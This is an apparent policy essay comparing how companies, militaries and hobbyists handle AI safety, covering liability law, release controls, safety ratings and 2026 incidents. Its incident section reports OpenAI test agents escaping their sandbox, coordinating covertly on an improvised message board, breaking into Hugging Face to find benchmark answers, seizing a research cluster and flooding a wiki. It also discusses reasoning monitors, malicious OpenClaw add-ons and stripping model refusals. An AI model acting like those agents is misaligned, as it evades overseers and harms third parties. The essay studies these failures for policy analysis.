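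European regulators have no power over purely military systems under the AI Act, because the Act excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company made it. A company can therefore have duties under the Act for its civilian model but none for a purely military version.

### What armies have instead of lawsuits

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to spare them. Military courts can try soldiers who break it, inspectors can investigate, and legislatures can hold hearings or withhold funding. These checks apply even when no one can afford to compensate the victims. The threat of prison may also worry an officer more than a fine worries a company's managers.

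Military justice punishes individuals for wrongdoing, but many disasters happen without a guilty person. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. AI could make guilt harder to establish. Commanders are supposed to verify the targets that AI suggests, but the Brennan Center warns that they may come to defer to it too readily. If a strike goes wrong, the officer can blame the approved system, and the official who approved it can blame the officer.

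### Free software and its exemptions

Open-source licences usually offer software "as is". The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, excludes warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. This helps protect developers from claims by users who accepted the licence. If a hobbyist's AI agent damages a stranger's computer, the stranger may still have a negligence claim because they never accepted the licence. But few lawyers would take the case, because the hobbyist has little money to pay damages.

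A hobbyist without a company might lose a home in a lawsuit, while a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. Strict liability could therefore make some hobbyists stop publishing, including those whose software is useful and fairly safe, which is the best argument for exempting them.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the technical documentation required of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so a company can't avoid its safety duties by publishing a frontier model's weights. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models that the developer makes money from.

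Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so most hobbyists who do it don't take on these duties.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a robot and sells the robot, the company is liable for defects in the software too. This gives companies a reason to check volunteers' code, a reason that is absent when hobbyists share programs with each other.

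### Control over releases

In 2026 the US government also began to control when companies could release their strongest models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export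 restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the text was still unpublished in mid-October.

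A government that can stop a release can act before anyone is harmed, whether or not the company could pay for a disaster. But if the process is secret, developers can't prepare for its standards, and officials could use it to punish a company they dislike. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but it distrusts the administration's motives, partly because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over its contract.

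The same power is much weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is also unclear whether constitutional free speech protection covers model weights.

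In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

### Bills that would add liability

Congress had passed none of its main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The bill generally requires victims to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the running example, they would have to discover that the $20 million fix existed. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set back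 American AI and the economy.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Customers have little reason to demand this liability, which covers misalignment or something close to it. Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Department could block dangerous releases. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger rules.

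*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

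The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable. It would also cancel contracts that force other businesses to cover a developer's damages. The institute argues that this would give developers a reason to make models safe before release.

### Is it profit, or the law?

Companies are the easiest developers to hold liable, because they have assets, offices and no general immunity. If they are more careful than hobbyists or armies, liability may be the reason. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the profit motive, though, because a fine changes a company's behaviour by threatening its profits. The same fine might do little to change a government department's behaviour, because taxpayers would pay it.

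Developers took some precautions before the law required them. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which several companies already had. Such laws make it harder for developers to abandon their promises, but they may not require much new caution.

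Companies also try to influence the law. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases harder to stop. Anthropic had long called for strong regulation, so the draft is some evidence that a company's commercial interests can weaken the rules it supports.

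Liability is least useful against catastrophes, because no company could pay for the worst ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) still wants liability for severe harms as a backstop to regulation, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. That would help with disasters that a large company could survive financially.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge developers for catastrophic risk in advance, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal it. The earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the weakness behind that risk also causes five minor accidents a year, a court could add $20 million to each judgment. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional.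 If each accident did $1 million of harm, the court could add only about $9 million. The method also fails for any risk that doesn't cause smaller accidents first.

Regulators can avoid these problems by examining a model before release, if they get the power to do so in time. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

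## What do surveys and ratings of developers show?

Surveys and ratings record what developers do, or at least what they tell the public they do, while incentives and laws only suggest how careful each kind of developer should be. GCRI's 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects come closest to comparing the sectors directly.

In 2011, Baum and colleagues asked experts on AGI about the merits of developing it in companies, open-source communities or the US military. GCRI reports that the experts disagreed, especially about open-source communities and the military.

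### Companies, universities and people on their own

For the 2020 survey, GCRI's researchers searched papers, project websites, news articles and code repositories. They recorded each project's type of institution and any military connection, and put its engagement with AGI safety into one of four categories:

- **Active:** the project makes dedicated efforts on safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges the issue but makes no dedicated effort.
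- **Dismissive:** it argues that the concerns are mistaken.
- **Unspecified:** there is too little public information to judge.

Of the 72 projects, 18 were active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive and 38 unspecified. The table breaks down the active and moderate projects, using the survey's totals and its appendix, which describes every project.

| Type of institution | Projects | Active | Moderate | Active or moderate |
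|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 42 | 9 | 10 | 19 (45%) |
| University only | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 (38%) |
| Non-profit only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 (75%) |
| Government only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two types | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 (50%) |
| No institution | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 (14%) |
| *Any military connection (also counted above)* | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 (33%) |

The gap between companies and universities is so small that one more engaged university project would have closed it. If only dedicated work counts, universities were ahead, 31% to 21%. All four dismissive projects were companies. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) had found corporate projects more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. GCRI repeated in 2020 that academic projects had done relatively little, but the 2020 counts give that claim little support.

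The seven projects with no institution are the closest to hobbyists, and they engaged with safety less often than projects at companies, universities or non-profits. Only Binary Neurons Network, a project by the Russian programmer Ilya Shishkin, engaged with it. He wrote that AI is "certainly unsafe" and that our only hope is for it to take pity on us, which GCRI coded as moderate engagement.

Size doesn't explain the hobbyists' low score. All seven of their projects were small, but 8 of the 18 small companies engaged with safety. The low score might be due to chance, since seven projects drawn at random from the 49 in these two groups would include at most one engaged project about 13% of the time.

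The nine projects with military connections provide little evidence about armed forces, because most were university groups that took research money from bodies such as the US Office of Naval Research. Such funding made no visible difference among purely academic projects, where two of the five with military connections engaged with safety, compared with three of the eight others. The projects closest to defence contractors were Cyc, whose parent company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism, and Soar, which has a spin-off company that advertises military uses. GCRI coded Cyc's engagement with safety as active and Soar's as unspecified. It found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but a secret programme would not have shown up.

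### What counted as engagement

GCRI based its ratings on statements, and very different statements could earn the same rating. It rated DeepMind active because DeepMind worked with OpenAI on long-term safety research. It gave the same rating to Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company, because its website described its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. GCRI rated Monad moderate even though its founder thought nobody needed to think about safety if they built AGI properly. It rated Microsoft's AI research group, one of the largest projects in the survey, unspecified.

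Judging projects by their public statements about safety favours companies over hobbyists. A company can easily add a line about safety to the website it uses to attract customers and investors. Someone who posts code on GitHub has less reason to write one. GCRI acknowledged that some projects might appear responsible in public but act recklessly in private.

The survey is also dated. GCRI collected the data between June and September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. GCRI warned that the picture would look substantially different if AGI came from deep learning. It also searched for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none, whereas current raters treat Alibaba as one of the main developers to watch.

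### Grades for nine companies

The best-known current rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent it to seven outside experts. These included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the race models. The experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0.

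| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
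| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

No company did well, and all of them did worst on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. The best grade in that category was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed it.

Open-weight developers seem to score lower than closed ones. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are best known for open-weight models, average 0.64 points, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32. But three of the four open-weight developers are Chinese, so their scores may reflect differences between countries. The institute tried to allow for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules, so that they wouldn't mistake different legal traditions for carelessness. Open weights are also unlikely to explain all of the low scores, because xAI, which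 sells access to its leading models, scored about the same as the open-weight group.

The gap is much smaller for current harms, the area that depends least on companies' promises. It covers safety benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and resistance to users who try to remove safeguards. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. They fell behind mainly on documentation, as neither had published a full safety framework. The institute attributes much of their rating to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership by the companies. One reviewer cautioned that this area is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", since benchmarks miss problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

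The five companies that answered the institute's survey are also the top five overall. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, didn't answer this one and fell from a D to an F. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and answers can fill gaps that would otherwise count against a company. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. We can't tell from the grades how much each of these factors matters.

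Two of the indicators make the index hard to use as evidence about the profit motive. One gives credit for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, so the institute has already assumed that profit is a danger to be restrained. A company can't earn those points by showing that its customers demand safe products. The other covers how much a company supplies AI to armed forces and what safeguards it applies, but not how carefully the military itself builds or tests AI. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it had lost Pentagon business by insisting on two limits.

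### Who tells the public most

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope and measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score each company on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, risks, safeguards and effects on society. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

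Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, well below the year before. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, because the raters had added new companies and made several indicators stricter. When the index began in 2023, it covered ten companies and the highest scores were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

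IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, and the business software company Writer came second with 72 (AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*). IBM was the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. They disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

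All 13 are companies, so the profit motive can't account for an 81-point difference between them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. That may understate the role of incentives, because the companies have different customers. IBM and Writer sell mostly to businesses, which may ask where training data came from before they sign a contract, while Midjourney sells image generation largely to individuals, who rarely ask.

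Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency either, because a company can release them without disclosing how it made the model. IBM, which releases the weights of its Granite models, scored highest for transparency, but the other open-weight developers scored far lower.

The ranking may depend partly on who prepared each company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including IBM and Writer. The raters prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Midjourney. A company's own staff know where to find its disclosures and can decide to disclose more while preparing the report.

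The raters have ties to the industry too. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 edition, took a job at Google that October. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* discloses this and adds that the team had already finalized the scores and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

A company could get a perfect disclosure score for a dangerous model by publishing every detail about it, including the tests it failed. Disclosure helps because outsiders can find problems and press the company to fix them, but they do this after the ratings are finished.

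### Agents built on other companies' models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products that carry out tasks for their users, such as browsing websites or running business software. Staufer, Feng and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates because they were widely used and could act with limited supervision. The products include chat products such as Claude Code, browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet and workplace tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information on each agent, using public documents and in some cases accounts they created. They didn't test how the agents behaved or give them overall scores.

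Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents had their own safety evaluations. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026) reports that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results and that 23 agents showed no evidence of outside testing. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries. By publication, 23% had replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents, according to the AI Agent Index website.

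A field can be empty even when someone has done the safety work, because nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish their own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues left those tests out because they wanted to assess the agent rather than the model inside it. This is sensible, because a model that behaves well in conversation may do something harmful once it can send emails and spend money. But it makes the index a better measure of what companies add to a model than of all the safety work behind a product.

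The index's selection rules exclude hobbyist projects unless they are popular. An agent needed at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars if it was open-source, or it had to come from a company worth $1 billion or more or a developer prominent in AI safety agreements or industry bodies. It also had to work without much setup. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns. OpenClaw, the best-known agent to begin as a hobby, attracted wide attention only in 2026, after the index's cut-off date of 31 December 2025.

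### How much could the sector explain?

Ratings vary so much among companies that knowing a developer is commercial does little to predict its rating. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, though both sell AI models and need to satisfy investors. Location doesn't explain the differences well either, because the US, China and Europe each have at least one company with a failing grade. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

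Money alone doesn't explain the differences in grades. Meta can afford as much safety work as almost anyone but got a D+. Its grade rose from a D in the previous edition while OpenAI's fell from a C+ to a C, though both companies sought profit throughout. The differences seem to come from more specific things, such as what the founders believe, who the customers are and what the company thinks it can do without consequences.

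But a wide spread among companies doesn't prove that the sectors are equally safe on average. The nine scores have a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of about 0.8 points. Suppose reviewers could grade nine hobbyist projects fairly on the same scale, and the projects had the same spread but an average half a point lower. The share of the variation in all 18 scores that sector would account for is

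(gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [(gap ÷ 2)² + spread²] = 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.8²) ≈ 9%

If the gap were a full point, the share would be 28%. Someone choosing between two particular developers would still learn more from examining each one than from knowing its sector. But a one-point gap would matter a great deal to a government deciding which sector to encourage, because it would care about the average.

Nobody has measured the difference in safety between profit-motivated developers and military or hobbyist ones. GCRI's survey covers several sectors but sorts projects into only four crude categories of engagement with safety, and about half of the projects are "unspecified". The newer ratings are much more detailed but cover almost only companies.

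### Developers that nobody grades

No public rating covers military systems on the same terms as commercial ones. The Pentagon's weapons testers and Congress's auditors examine military programmes, but they don't score them against OpenAI or Google, and much of their evidence is secret. Applying a company's rating to a military system based on its model would also be misleading, because the military may have changed the safeguards, and a model reliable enough to summarise reports may not be reliable enough to recommend targets.

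Hobbyists would score very poorly on the existing scales, partly because some of the indicators don't apply to them. Three of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators concern whistleblowing, which is irrelevant to a person who works alone. Such a person probably also has no board, safety framework or procedure for notifying governments. A lone programmer who releases a spelling checker doesn't need any of these, but one who removes the safeguards from a powerful model might do serious damage.

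The ratings also reward disclosure, and companies disclose more than other developers. Companies employ people to write model reports, answer questionnaires and sign international commitments, and a good grade can help them attract customers or staff. An armed force may have to hide its test results from enemies. A volunteer may publish all their code but never write a document that a rater would recognise as a safety policy.

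Disclosure is still some evidence of care. It is hard for a company to publish a detailed test of whether its model helps people build weapons without having run one, and other researchers can criticise the method once it is public. But companies choose what to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute can't verify most of it. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely publish that information. Its report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing differences between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public and how their companies behaved.

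Testing AI systems would be fairer than grading documents, and government institutes already test the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. But to compare the sectors, the Pentagon would have to let outsiders test its systems, and someone would have to choose which of the many thousands of hobbyist models to include.

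## What do incidents in each sector show?

A company can write a good safety policy for raters, but it has less control over what outsiders learn when its system fails in public. Each sector had at least one major failure in 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenClaw, the agent program that began as a hobby, spread to a huge number of people early in the year while researchers were still finding serious flaws in it. On 28 February, a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 100 children during a US campaign planned with the help of AI.

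These cases show what went wrong, whom it hurt, who noticed, how soon the public found out and what the developers changed. They are famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often each kind of developer fails.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks from a difficult benchmark, ExploitGym, in an environment without open internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks, to find the limit of what the models could do.

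OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased research model found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems and used them to reach the internet. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

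This was misalignment, since OpenAI didn't intend its models to cheat or to attack a real company. But the agents don't seem to have been pursuing freedom or power for its own sake. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals.

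The test encouraged the cheating. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the others.

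OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the tests resumed, and the agents had built a new board by 8 July.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The reason for switching off the customer filters doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without making them worse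 at hacking.

OpenAI protected its paying customers better than it protected the rest of the world from its experiments. When it later tested for the same behaviour with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. This is consistent with concerns about models that companies use only internally.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day. They told Hugging Face, and the link was made public on 21 July.

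Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had to rebuild computers and replace passwords and keys. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI said its customers lost no data, and there were no reports of physical harm.

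The investigation also showed that safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This supports the argument that open weights help defenders, although it may only show that commercial developers need a quick way to approve people who are under attack.

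OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had been less open about a less publicised incident, in which its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found the posts in early September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then admitted it hadn't told the public, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

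OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in publications. The Hugging Face break-in had a corporate victim, so the company followed its usual procedure for security incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a plausible reason for treating the two cases differently. As a result, the public heard promptly about the break-in, which another company had already announced, but learned of the other incident only after outsiders uncovered it.

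The AI Kill Switch Act, the first bill to respond to the break-in, wouldn't have closed this gap. Two members of Congress introduced it on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of AI evading control. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report only a few kinds of serious event, and only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face incident happened during structured testing, so the bill wouldn't have required a company to report it.

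### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training and restricted access to the research model. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in late-stage training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible.

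These are substantial changes, and some of them slow down research. OpenAI had a strong selfish reason to make them, because the agents had also taken full control of one of its own research clusters. Defenders of the profit motive expect companies to fix problems that threaten their business, as OpenAI did here. But OpenAI had let the problem grow for two months first, and the September pause in training suggests that it wasn't satisfied with its first round of fixes.

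### OpenClaw grows faster than its defences

OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, about two months after Peter Steinberger released the first version. It runs on the user's computer and can read email, open files, browse the web and send messages. Anyone who takes over the agent can do the same things.

Security researchers soon found a way to do that. An attacker could take control of the agent if a user clicked on one malicious link. The US National Vulnerability Database lists this flaw as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The project had fixed it by 30 January, before the details became widely known. This was fast for any developer, but the fix protected only users who installed the new version.

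Many users had also set the program up unsafely. On 31 January Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 copies that anyone online could reach. Other companies soon published much higher numbers, partly because the program was spreading and partly because they counted differently. An attacker may still need a password to get into a reachable copy, so these numbers don't show how many users were victims.

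OpenClaw's add-ons were a bigger problem. Users can download these "skills", which teach the agent new tasks, from a site called ClawHub. In early February the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of them and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Many posed as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and tried to install software that steals passwords. Almost anyone could publish a skill, because the site required little more than a week-old GitHub account.

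A company that opened an app store with one malicious app in eight would lose customers and probably face lawsuits. Steinberger had no customers to lose and no staff to check thousands of submissions. The project's openness helped criminals, but it also let anyone inspect the code and the add-ons, so outsiders found these problems within weeks and published them.

Nobody knows how many people lost money or data. Someone whose password was stolen by a fake skill may never connect the theft with OpenClaw, and no company help desk collects complaints.

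### What changed when its creator joined OpenAI

In early February, the project started scanning skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. About a week later Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenClaw would move to a foundation, with OpenAI's support, and remain open source.

The first important repairs came while OpenClaw was still a hobbyist project. Public criticism and Steinberger's own concern for it were enough to prompt them. Moving to a foundation supported by OpenAI changed the project's resources more than its incentives. OpenAI's support presumably brings more money and expertise, and OpenAI would be embarrassed by a disaster in a program so closely associated with one of its employees. But users still don't pay for OpenClaw, and a foundation has much less to lose in court than OpenAI does.

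OpenClaw's later failures are harder to assign to a sector. In late February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the program had begun deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to ask first. It had apparently lost her instruction when it shortened its record of a long conversation. By then, the program's creator worked for a company, it ran on a model that a company had trained, and volunteers maintained much of its code.

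If companies keep hiring the people behind the most popular hobbyist projects, the projects whose failures matter most will leave the hobbyist category. Those that remain will look harmless because few people use them.

### The school in Minab

The Minab strike did far more harm than the other two incidents, but the public knows much less about why it happened. AI's role is the most disputed part.

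Two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School on the first day of the war. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports. The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images suggest that the separation was complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

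US forces relied on the Maven Smart System during the campaign. This software from the defence contractor Palantir combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Senior US officials said they had used it to identify top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

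The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. It found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence".

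### How much of it was Maven's fault?

Most accounts of Maven's role come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven. US databases still listed the site as military. Staff fed that record into Maven with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why.

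One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. OpenAI had the same kind of failure in May, when people who had seen the warning signs didn't get them to the people who needed them. CNN's sources described a worse failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that these alerts were built into the platform used to develop targets. If both accounts are accurate, some staff trusted software to warn them about old data while others dismissed the warnings they got.

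Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for supplying the intelligence or finding faults in it. It also said there was no evidence of an error in Maven. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

Independent reporting supports part of Palantir's defence. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who built the target lists. The site had probably been on such a list for years, so the same mistake could have happened without AI. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet for the address. Reviewers could ask to use the military's image-comparison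 software, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Software can work as its developer intended and still make an accident more likely. If Maven turned hours of work into minutes, staff had fewer chances to notice a mistake, and those who thought Maven was checking the data had less reason to look for one. After the strike, Palantir added features that check for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that a useful check was feasible and that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon had insisted on it beforehand, though it doesn't prove that the features would have saved the school.

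The military had also cut the staff who might have caught the error by hand. Besides shrinking its independent weapons-testing office, the Pentagon had let its teams for preventing civilian harm fall by roughly 90% over several years. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, which is a little over a working week for ten people but about three months of full-time work for one. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

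### Nine months without a report

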